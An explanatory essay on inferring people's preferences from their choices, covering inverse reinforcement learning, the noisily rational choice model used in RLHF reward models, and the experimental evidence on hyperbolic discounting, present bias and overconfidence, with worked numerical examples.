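# Hyperbolic Discounting and Overconfidence in Inferring Human Preferences from Choices

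## How preferences are inferred from choices

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to predict how households would respond to a tax that no government has yet tried. Computer scientists use it to build systems that act on a person's behalf without a written list of that person's wishes. Both observe only choices, so they have to assume something about how preferences produce them. They usually assume that people do roughly what best satisfies their preferences, with some random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes. Two of the best-studied causes are hyperbolic discounting, a way of weighing delayed rewards that makes people reverse their plans as a reward comes near, and overconfidence, which makes people act on beliefs that are too favourable or too certain. An observer who ignores these can predict a person's behaviour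 quite well and still get the person's preferences wrong.

Suppose Maya takes cake rather than fruit for dessert. Inferring that she likes cake better requires assuming that she takes what she likes best. If she wrongly believed the fruit was three days old, her choice is no evidence about how she ranks cake against fresh fruit. If she has been trying to give up sugar for a year and gives in whenever cake is in front of her, she may well want the fruit more. What we can infer from the same choice therefore depends on how we assume she made it.

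People constantly infer preferences from choices, and seem to be fairly good at allowing for errors in those choices. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled how people infer others' goals and beliefs as working backwards from their actions, on the assumption that they plan approximately rationally. In the experiments of *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, participants inferred others' preferences much as such a model predicts, and did not expect the people they watched to be perfect maximisers.

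### Rewards, policies and planners

A *reward function*, which economists call a utility function, represents what a person wants by giving each outcome a number, such as 2 for fruit and 1 for cake. A *policy* is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Anyone who watches Maya for long enough can learn her policy, but no one can observe her reward function.

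Most choices come in sequences, where one step matters because of what it leads to. The standard description of such a sequence is a *Markov decision process*. It has states (where Maya is standing, what is left on the counters), actions (join the queue, walk over to the fruit) and transition probabilities (the chance that the fruit is gone by the time she gets there). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how she got there. The process also includes a reward function and a rule for weighing later rewards against earlier ones.

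That last rule is nearly always *exponential discounting*. A reward that arrives after delay t gets the weight

d(t) = γ^t

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it is a day away and 8.1 if it is two days away. The exponential form has a property that no other form has. Compare a reward x at delay t with a reward y one day later. Their present values are γ^t · x and γ^(t+1) · y. Divide both by γ^t and the comparison is between x and γ · y, with t gone. Whichever of the two Maya prefers a month ahead, she still prefers on the day, so she never reverses a plan merely because time has passed.

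The value of an action, written Q\*(s, a), is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of everything that follows, assuming the person acts as well as possible from then on. Maya gets no reward from the walk to the fruit counter itself, so its value comes from the fruit she gets there.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term *planner* for a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The reward function represents everything a person wants, while the planner includes all of their skill, limits and biases. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour by assuming a planner and finding a reward function that would lead it to produce that behaviour. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts with a reward function and finds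 a good policy by trial and error.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that even assuming a perfect planner, a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. A reward of zero everywhere, for instance, makes every policy optimal. As a rule of thumb, they picked the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the person's ranking of outcomes.

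### The noisily rational model

A perfect planner is too strict for people. If Maya takes cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, with nothing else changed, a perfect planner can account for it only by an exact tie. The common remedy is the *noisily rational* or Boltzmann model, on which better actions are more likely and no action is impossible:

P(action) = exp(α × value of the action) / sum of exp(α × value) over all available actions

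The noise parameter α sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At α = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as α grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best one. If fruit is worth 2 to Maya, cake is worth 1, and α = 1, she takes fruit with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and cake with probability about 0.27.

Economists derived the same formula in a different way and call it the multinomial logit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields converged on it. Economists, however, interpret the noise as a limit on what the observer can see. The person may be choosing perfectly, and the choice looks random only because the observer sees just part of what the person sees. Maya took the cake on Monday because the pears were bruised that day, but the observer's data don't record bruises. The arithmetic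 is the same under this interpretation, but none of the choices are mistakes.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one derivation of the exponential form. They assume that a person gets, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available reward, and otherwise assume as little as possible about how the person chooses (formally, they maximise entropy). The Boltzmann formula follows from these assumptions, but using it is still a modelling choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another family, random-utility models, in which the person maximises perfectly over randomly perturbed values, and argues that inferring human values accurately will take richer models than the Boltzmann one.

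According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms nonetheless assume that the observed person is optimal, noisily rational, or optimal in a closely related sense that rewards randomness in the policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that the value in the formula is usually Q\* under exponential discounting with a fixed γ. This means the observer assumes the person is consistent over time before seeing any of their choices.

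### Running the model backwards

The observer starts out not knowing whether Maya is a cake-lover (cake 2, fruit 1) or a fruit-lover (fruit 2, cake 1). The observer gives each hypothesis a probability of one half and assumes α = 1.

On Monday Maya takes cake. A cake-lover does that with probability 0.73 and a fruit-lover with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to what happened, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

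P(cake-lover | cake) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

Each time Maya chooses cake, the odds in favour of "cake-lover" rise by a factor of 0.73 / 0.27, which is e, or about 2.7, and each time she chooses fruit, they fall by the same factor. After ten days with seven cakes and three fruits, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the observer is 98 per cent sure that Maya prefers cake.

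The result depends heavily on the assumed α. If the observer had assumed that Maya was very reliable, with α = 3, seeing her choose cake once would have raised the probability to 95 per cent. With α = 0, the probability would have stayed at one half however many times she chose cake.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extended this calculation to full Markov decision processes. Their method replaces the simple value with Q\*, multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed actions, and multiplies the result by a prior over reward functions. The prior can include background knowledge, such as that most states in a planning problem are worth little and a few are goals. Each candidate reward function has its own Q\*, which takes a lot of computation to find, so they wrote a sampling algorithm that avoids solving each problem from scratch. In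 tests on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states, they simulated one agent that had stopped learning slightly short of the optimum and another that planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the full horizon. Their method recovered both agents' true rewards more closely than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, which suggests that a model of noisy rationality can still work when the agent is modestly imperfect.

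### An error that always points the same way

Random errors average out over many choices. Suppose Maya prefers fruit to cake and α = 1, so that she takes fruit on about 73 days in every 100. There is roughly a 3 per cent chance that she takes cake on most of the first ten days and misleads the observer for a while, but she would practically never take cake on most of a hundred days. For any α above zero, however noisy the choices, the model has the person choose the higher-value option more than half the time. An observer who uses this model will therefore always come to infer that the most frequent choice is the favourite.

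Suppose instead that the canteen keeps its cake next to the till. Maya still values fruit at 2 and cake at 1, and would say so when calm, but seeing the cake as she chooses adds a pull of 2 that she does not endorse. She now chooses as if cake were worth 3, and takes it with probability e³ / (e³ + e²), which is 0.73 again. The observer cannot distinguish her from someone who prefers cake. Seven cakes in ten days make the observer 98 per cent sure of the wrong answer, and more data makes the observer even surer of it, with 73 cakes in a hundred days bringing the odds to about 10²⁰ to 1. Checking the observer's predictions would not reveal the mistake, because the observer gives cake a probability of 73 per cent, which is correct.

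Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) make the same point in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who treats deviations from optimal choice as random noise concludes that this person values smoking, and can still predict the person's smoking very accurately.

*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared two observers inferring their preferences, one who knew the bias and one who always assumed noisy rationality. The loss in accuracy from assuming the wrong model of how someone plans was much larger than the differences between one known bias and another. In one case, a short-sighted walker on a grid plans at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because the larger one is beyond that range. The observer who assumes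 noisy rationality infers that the near reward must be almost as good as the far one, or better. The size of the loss may not carry over from these simulations to real people, but the same mechanism applies in Maya's case.

Researchers can test a planner, the assumed model of how people turn preferences into choices, by giving people a task where the reward is known, such as a game with a score, and checking whether the planner predicts what they do. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if noisy rationality cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, then nobody can recover the correct reward from behaviour alone by assuming it.

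### Predicting people and helping them

If Maya's observer only wanted to predict how many cakes to stock, her policy would be enough. The observer could learn it from examples of her choices without judging whether those choices were good. Researchers call this imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) contrasts asking how an expert acts with asking why.

The reasons behind people's choices start to matter when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so there was no record of how Danes behave under a lower one. Economists estimated the preferences behind existing car purchases and used them to predict what the same people would do under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens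 better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. On a larger scale, Google Maps engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting routes were 16 to 24 per cent better on the company's measure of quality.

*Value learning* is the more ambitious project of building AI systems that act on learned human preferences in general, and it requires a reward function. A system that copies Maya perfectly will give her cake on 73 days in 100. To serve her better than her own choices do, it has to identify which of those choices were mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, therefore argues that the usual machine learning standard, on which a more accurate model is a better one, is not enough here, because perfect accuracy leads to perfect mimicry "and no farther". Anything IRL can add beyond mimicry comes from its model of human error,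 which determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano grants that a crude error model is good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, which fits the success with map routes. He doubts that it would be good enough for running a company or designing a city.

Large language models already depend on this choice model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training them, people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score such that

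P(a person prefers response A to response B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default for such training. It is also the noisily rational formula with two options and α = 1, as in the example of Maya's dessert. Jeon and colleagues show that this connection between feedback and choice is quite general. A comparison is a choice between two options that the person can see, a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, and even switching a robot off is a choice not to let it continue.

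Human judgements do not always fit a single set of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce, and that groups of annotators can want different things. Biases that annotators share are also a problem, because the standard method mistakes them for preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method uses a single rationality parameter, α, for all feedback, and so treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform noise. If three in four annotators choose the worse of two answers because of a bias, the best-fitting scores put the worse answer ahead by ln 3, about 1.1. Hiring more annotators with the same bias only makes the estimate of that gap more precise.

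## Hyperbolic discounting: the formulas and the evidence

On Sunday Maya decides to go for a run on Wednesday morning. On Wednesday morning she stays in bed, although the weather is as forecast and she slept well. An exponential discounter would never change her mind this way. Psychologists and economists have proposed other discount functions that allow for such reversals, and have spent decades testing which ones people follow. The formulas are simple, but the measurements are harder to interpret and support a weaker claim than AI researchers usually draw from them.

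### The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic formulas

*Hyperbolic discounting* gives a reward that arrives after delay t the weight

d(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k = 1 per day, the weights for today and the next three days are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Moving a reward from today to tomorrow halves its value. Moving it from day 10 to day 11 lowers its weight from 1/11 to 1/12, a loss of only 8 per cent.

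Suppose Maya can have either a reward of 10 on day 10 or a reward of 15 on day 11. On day 0 they are worth 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/12 = 1.25 to her, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On day 9 both are worth 5 (10/2 and 15/3). On day 10 she compares 10 now with 15/2 = 7.5, and takes the smaller reward. This is a *preference reversal*. She has learned nothing new about either reward, and only the delays have changed. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would value the two rewards in the ratio 10 to 13.5 on every one of those days, and wait.

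Economists more often use *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, also called β–δ discounting. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, describe it as the most widely used model of present-biased preferences. An immediate reward has weight 1, and every later reward has the weight

d(t) = β × δ^t

The factor δ plays the same role as γ in exponential discounting. The present bias β further discounts every reward that is not immediate, and with β = 1 the formula is exponential again. If β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 per day, Maya changes her mind on day 10. Before then, both of her rewards lie in the future, so β multiplies both and cancels out. She compares 10 with 0.99 × 15 = 14.85 and plans to wait. On day 10, β applies only to the larger reward, so she compares 10 with 0.6 × 0.99 × 15 = 8.91 and takes the smaller reward.

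Under the hyperbolic formula, the smaller reward becomes gradually more tempting as it approaches, whereas under the quasi-hyperbolic formula it becomes more tempting all at once, when it becomes immediate. Anyone who uses the quasi-hyperbolic formula therefore has to decide what counts as immediate (this minute or today, for example), and experimenters have found that this matters.

Researchers often simplify further by setting δ = 1. Akagi and Kurashima (2026), in *Delta Matters*, object that this makes a reward in 5 days worth the same as one in 365 days. They analyse an agent that must make enough progress towards a goal before a deadline, and that replans at every step. With exponential discounting, the agent either finishes the job or never starts it, whatever its δ. With a low enough β, it can also start and then give up partway, and a lower δ makes this more likely.

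### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz proved that every discount function other than the exponential can produce a reversal. Reversals can occur because the ratio d(t+1)/d(t), the fraction of a reward's present value that remains after one more day of waiting, changes with t. For the hyperbolic formula with k = 1, this ratio is 1/2 when t = 0 and 11/12 when t = 10. The ratio of Maya's smaller reward to her larger one is 10/15, or about 0.67, which lies between those two values. When the rewards are ten days away, the extra day reduces the larger reward's present value by only a twelfth, so she prefers to wait for it. When the smaller reward is available immediately, the extra day halves the larger reward's present value, so she prefers the smaller one.

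The same construction produces a preference reversal for any discount function whose ratio varies with t. If the ratio differs at two delays, the person will rank a pair of rewards whose own ratio lies between those two values one way at one delay and the other way at the other. Reversals are impossible only if the ratio is the same number γ at every delay. Then d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ × γ, and in general d(t) = γ^t.

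Strotz's result implies that a hyperbolic discounter can abandon a plan, but she will still carry out many of them. If the larger reward were 25 instead of 15, Maya would wait for it even on day 10, since 25/2 is more than 10. The argument also assumes that she uses the same discount function every day, always counting delays from the present. Much of the disagreement about the evidence depends on this assumption.

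### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

If a person's preferences change over time, it is not obvious what acting optimally means for them. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate illustrate this with a gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. The agent can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. If it buys, it can exercise at the next step, for a reward of −16, or go home. If it exercises, it gets a reward of 30 one step later. Going home gives a reward of 0, and the agent discounts by d(t) = 1/(1+t).

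At the start, the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1

so buying and exercising beats going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, that cost is in the past and the rest has moved one step closer. Exercising is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home beats it. What the agent does depends on how it deals with this change of mind.

A *resolute* agent sticks with the ranking it had at the start. It buys the membership and later exercises, even though by then it would rather not.

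A *naive* agent makes a new best plan at each step and takes that plan's first action, without noticing that it may not carry out the rest. It buys the membership because the full plan looks worth +1, and then goes home. Even by the agent's initial valuation, this outcome is worth −1, the worst of the three possible outcomes.

A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices correctly and plans around them. It knows that if it bought a membership, it would still go home and lose the 1 it spent, so it goes home straight away and gets 0.

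Neither the naive nor the sophisticated agent exercises, though both would have liked to at the start. Suppose the gym offered a contract that made it impossible to go home after buying. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 extra for it, because the contract raises its outcome from 0 to +1. The naive agent would pay nothing extra, because it expects to exercise anyway. Experimenters looking for self-knowledge therefore often test whether people want to restrict their own future options, which economists call a demand for *commitment*.

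With exponential discounting, the three agents behave identically, so there is no need to specify which one a person resembles. With other discount functions, predicting what a person will do requires specifying the type of agent too. Even that may not be enough, since Skalse and Abate prove that two policies with different values can both be sophisticated in the same situation. This can happen when the later self is indifferent between two actions but the earlier self is not, because the earlier self's best choice then depends on which action it expects the later self to take.

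In the quasi-hyperbolic model with δ = 1, exercising at this gym is worth −16 + 30β to an agent who has already bought the membership. Present bias therefore keeps the agent from going only if β is below about 0.53. An agent with β = 0.9 values exercising at +11, so they exercise.

### What people say on a single day

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people to imagine they had won $15 and to say how much they would want if they had to wait for the prize, so that waiting was as attractive as taking the $15 now. Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the median answers from one version as $30 for a wait of three months, $60 for one year and $100 for three years. An exponential discounter's answers would all imply the same annual rate. The median answers imply rates of 277 per cent, 139 per cent and 63 per cent, so people demanded a much higher rate for a short wait than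 for a long one.

The hyperbolic formula fits these answers better, though not perfectly. If $30 in three months is worth the same as $15 today, then 1 + k/4 = 2 and k is 4 per year. The one-year answer gives k = 3 and the three-year answer gives k = 1.9. So k varies by a factor of about two across the three questions, while the exponential rate varies by a factor of more than four.

Another problem with reading Thaler's answers as a discount curve is that all of his waits start today, so the short waits are also the ones that lie entirely in the near future. People may discount more per month over any short interval, whenever it begins. Psychologists call this *subadditivity*, and it would produce the same falling rates even if people gave the present no special status.

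In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) report the widest survey designed to separate these patterns, with 13,629 participants in 61 countries. They scaled the amounts to local incomes. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they still declined to wait, $750. To test for present bias, the researchers delayed both payments by a year, so someone who had needed $600 to wait chose between $500 in 12 months and $600 in 24. They tested for subadditivity with a question about a single wait of 24 months.

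Present bias and the other anomalies appeared in every country. Differences between countries accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in present bias, so it is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the Western students who take part in most laboratory studies. But within countries it was far from universal. The most common anomaly, discounting gains more than losses, appeared in 40 per cent of participants. About 11 per cent showed subadditivity, on a stricter test, and 14 per cent became more patient when the amounts were ten times larger. Neither formula can account for this last effect if value is proportional to money, because each applies the same weight to $500 and to $5,000.

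The money in this survey was hypothetical. Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that such answers usually resemble real choices, but they also found that people discounted much more steeply in countries with very high inflation. Someone who expects prices to double by next year has good reason to want the money now, regardless of their self-control.

### Why a steep curve is not yet a reversal

Thaler's participants and the people in the 61 countries each answered on a single day, and nobody checked later whether they stuck to their choices. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) shows what this evidence lacks by separating three properties that are easy to confuse.

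- *Stationarity*: on any given day, Maya's choice between a smaller reward and a larger one a week later does not depend on how far away the pair is.
- *Time invariance*: if someone asks Maya "this much now, or more in a week?" today and again next month, she gives the same answer.
- *Time consistency*: if Maya prefers the larger reward on a fixed date to the smaller one a week before it, she still prefers it when the dates arrive.

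Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A survey on a single day can only test stationarity, while a preference reversal is a failure of time consistency. Inferring reversals from such a survey therefore requires time invariance, the innocent-sounding assumption in Strotz's argument that people use the same discount function every day.

People can violate stationarity without ever changing their minds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses preferences about having wine on day 10. A preference tied to a particular date can violate stationarity even though the person's present and future selves agree about whether to have wine on that date. People can also reverse their plans after giving answers that satisfy stationarity and offer no hint of the reversal. A student asked today may be equally patient about this week and a week next month, then find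 next month that she has run out of cash and wants the money immediately.

To find out how often these cases occur, Halevy followed first-year students at the University of British Columbia. They already attended weekly economics tutorials, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. In week 0 they chose between $100 immediately and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. They also chose between $100 in week 4 and the same range of amounts in week 5. In week 4 they chose again between $100 immediately and a larger sum in week 5, and a coin toss decided whether the week 0 or the week 4 choice would count.

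On average, the students wanted about $3.70 extra to wait from week 0 to week 1, and about $4.20 extra to wait from week 4 to week 5. This small difference is the opposite of what present bias predicts. When week 4 came, they wanted about $4.90 extra for that same wait. They had become a little less patient as the money came near, though for the $100 payments the change was too small to rule out chance.

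Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 56 made exactly the same choice about weeks 4 and 5 both times. Allowing for slips of a dollar, about 60 per cent were consistent. Among the 61 who changed their minds, 25 had given stationary answers in week 0, so a one-day survey would have classed them as consistent. Another 15 students gave non-stationary answers and then stuck to them. The one-day test therefore misclassified 40 of the 117, about a third. Only 3 students showed the textbook pattern of being more impatient about the present than about the future on day one, and exactly as impatient again when the future arrived.

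Of the 61 students who reversed their choices, 37 did so in the direction of present bias. Of those 37, 18 had at some point chosen the immediate $100 over every later amount on offer, and Halevy suspects they were short of cash. A second experiment, with 59 students who did not know they would choose again, had similar results. That makes it unlikely that the consistent students were hedging against the coin toss.

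This evidence fits poorly with how AI researchers tend to summarise the field. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) write that behavioural science has "overwhelmingly found that humans discount hyperbolically". Their reason is that people switch to the larger reward when both rewards are moved further into the future. Many people do show this failure of stationarity, but it does not establish that the same people will abandon their plans.

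### Why money is a poor measure, and what effort shows

Halevy's students chose between sums of money, as participants in most such experiments do. But discount functions concern when people enjoy or suffer things, and people can receive money at one time and spend it at another.

Suppose Maya can borrow and save at 1 per cent a month, and an experimenter offers her £100 today or £105 in a month. However badly she wants a treat today, she does best to choose the £105 and borrow £100 for the treat. In a month she repays £101 and has £4 left. If the later sum were £100.50, she would do best to take the £100 and save it, however patient she is. Either way, her choice reflects the interest rate available to her and reveals nothing about her present bias. Few people may reason like this in a laboratory, and explaining the argument to participants in one experiment changed their choices only slightly.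 Another problem is that a later payment is less certain than money in the hand, because it depends on the experimenter keeping a promise and on the participant bothering to collect it.

In *Working Over Time* (2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger ran an experiment on unpleasant work because work, unlike money, can't be deposited in a bank. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks and promised each of them $100 at the end, so that pay did not depend on when they worked. The jobs were transcribing rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters and completing lines in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute.

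In week 1 the participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3. Depending on the exchange rate, each task done in week 2 would save them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2, with the work due that day, they made the same decisions again without seeing their earlier answers. The computer then picked one decision at random from either week, and they had to carry it out.

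Augenblick and colleagues modelled each participant as minimising

(tasks in week 2 + 10)^c + β × δ^7 × (tasks in week 3 + 10)^c

where the 10 stands for a minimum amount of work that everyone did each week, and c measures how quickly extra tasks become more tiresome. In the week 1 decisions both dates lie in the future, so β drops out. This makes it possible to estimate the parameters separately. The responses to different exchange rates determine c, and the change between week 1 and week 2 determines β.

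The 80 participants in the main analysis planned in week 1 to do an average of 26.6 tasks in week 2. When week 2 came, they cut this to 24.1, a drop of 9 per cent. The estimated β was 0.89, clearly below 1. Most of the same people also divided sums of money between dates. For money, β was 0.97, or 0.99 using only three-week delays, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. Individuals' present bias for work and for money were essentially uncorrelated.

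In week 4 the participants could choose whether their early or their late decisions should be more likely to count. When the choice was free, 59 per cent favoured their early decisions. These people had earlier cut their planned work by 3.6 tasks on average, against 0.9 for the rest. This is good evidence that some people know about their own present bias, because someone who had merely made a mistake in week 1, or learned something new by week 2, would have no reason to commit to their early decisions. But they did not value commitment highly, since 91 per cent of participants preferred to stay flexible when committing cost 25 cents.

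Halevy is not convinced that the difference between money and effort is real. The participants made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and the later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. The early decisions also had only a 10 per cent chance of counting and the later ones 90 per cent, and such differences in risk are known to affect people's choices. The link with commitment partly answers these doubts, since it is hard to see why a change of setting would make people want to bind themselves.

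### How large is present bias?

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All the estimates came from experiments using a *convex time budget*, in which people divide a budget between two dates instead of choosing one. About 77 per cent of the estimates were below 1. The average was about 0.95 overall, 0.98 to 0.99 for money, and 0.88 to 0.91 for effort.

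These averages may be too low, because researchers who find no present bias may be less likely to report it. Imai and colleagues found signs of this. Less precise estimates tended to show more present bias, especially for effort. One standard correction extrapolates this trend to a hypothetical study with no sampling error and puts β at 0.99 even for effort, which means almost no present bias. Two other corrections give 0.90 and 0.93. With only 24 effort estimates from nine studies, it's difficult to know which correction to trust. About 0.9 is a reasonable best guess for effort, but a handful of new studies could change it.

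Other features of these experiments push the estimates in the opposite direction. To make early and late payments equally convenient, many experimenters delivered the "immediate" money later the same day. *How Soon is Now?*, which reports on an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, points out that such small delays could explain why present bias over money seems to vanish. Consistent with this explanation, the meta-analysis found that studies that paid people before they left the session tended to find more present bias than studies that paid by the end of the day.

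Present bias also seems to depend on how certain people are that their choice will take effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and once when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the workers knew that their decision would take effect. In most experiments, including the one with Greek letters and Tetris, participants make many decisions and only one of them counts. Even the immediate consequences of each decision are therefore unlikely to happen, and the estimates of β may be too close to 1.

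Akagi and Kurashima take the realistic range of β to be about 0.5 to 0.9, based on research from 2021 and 2024. This is a wide range. With δ close to 1, a person with β = 0.9 chooses a smaller immediate reward only when the later one is less than about 11 per cent larger. A person with β = 0.5 chooses it whenever the later one is less than about twice as large. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the person with β = 0.9 goes to the gym after buying the membership, while the person with β = 0.5 stays at home.

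People also vary widely around these averages. In the effort experiment, 56 per cent of participants were present-biased, but 29 per cent had the opposite bias and took on more work on the day than they had planned. An observer who used the same published value of β to correct everyone's choices would correct many of them by the wrong amount, and more than a quarter in the wrong direction.

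## Overconfidence: its three forms and the evidence

To infer Maya's preferences from her choices, an observer needs to know what she believes about the future as well as how she discounts it. Suppose she enters a half-marathon because she expects to be ready after eight weeks of training, but she will need sixteen. Her belief is overconfident, but psychologists use that word for three different errors, and a person can make one while making the opposite of another.

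### Three errors under one name

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separate the three. Suppose Maya takes a ten-question quiz.

- *Overestimation*: she thinks she got five questions right, but she got three.
- *Overplacement*: she thinks she had the best score in the room, but half the others did better.
- *Overprecision*: she is 90 per cent sure that she scored between four and six, but ranges she is that sure of contain the right answer only half the time.

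Someone is well *calibrated* if the things they are 90 per cent sure of turn out to be true 90 per cent of the time. One wrong answer therefore can't show overprecision, so researchers need many judgements, from one person or a group, to measure it.

About 64 per cent of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found examined overestimation, 31 per cent overprecision and 5 per cent overplacement. Researchers routinely assumed that all three had the same cause. The most popular method cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. Experimenters ask, for example, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure the person is of the answer. People who are 90 per cent sure and right 70 per cent of the time overestimate their performance and are also too sure of what they know. Asking people to estimate their score on a whole quiz avoids this problem, because someone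 can underestimate their score and still be too sure of that estimate.

### Why hard and easy tasks have opposite effects

Moore and Healy measured all three errors in the same people. They gave 82 participants 18 ten-question trivia quizzes: six easy, six medium and six hard. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and a randomly chosen earlier participant. Participants earned more for ranking higher and for predicting more accurately.

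Overestimation was the estimated score minus the actual score. For overplacement, Moore and Healy used

(own estimated score − other's estimated score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

The second bracket ensures that people who think they did better, and really did, don't count as overplacing themselves. The averages after each quiz, before participants learned their scores, were:

| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
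|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but underestimated how well they had done compared with others. On easy quizzes, both errors were reversed.

Moore and Healy explain this by the fact that people know more about their own performance than about other people's. Suppose everyone expects to score 5, but the quiz is so hard that everyone scores 1. Maya has a fairly good sense of how she did, so she gives that evidence a weight of 0.8 and her earlier expectation a weight of 0.2. She estimates her own score at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. She knows less about how others did, so she weights the two equally for them and gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. She has overestimated her score by 0.8 and placed herself 1.2 below people who did just as well.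 If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 9, the same weights give 8.2 for her and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score but thinks she beat them.

In both cases, Maya is sensibly moving partway from an old expectation towards uncertain evidence, not flattering herself. This looks like a bias only to someone who already knows the scores. The same reasoning can explain why smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but believe they are at less risk than other smokers.

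The theory doesn't explain overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. Moore and Healy took the range of scores that came closest to each person's 90 per cent interval. On average, participants gave these ranges a probability of 90.5 per cent, but the ranges contained the actual score only 73.1 per cent of the time. Overprecision was worst in predictions made before the quiz, when participants knew least. Those ranges contained the actual score 55.1 per cent of the time, compared with 85.6 per cent for predictions made just after the quiz.

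### Executives' forecasts of the stock market

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), looked for overprecision in people who make forecasts for a living and have more at stake than students guessing trivia scores. In 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011, they asked senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, to predict the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The executives also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of rising above. If their estimates were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between the two figures 80 per cent of the time.

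The actual return fell within the executives' 80 per cent range for 36.3 per cent of the 13,346 forecasts. Their ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80 per cent of yearly returns since 1950 had spanned 42.2 points. The average forecast return was 5.8 per cent, below the long-run average of 8.4 per cent. The executives' ranges were therefore too narrow, even though their forecasts were not unusually optimistic.

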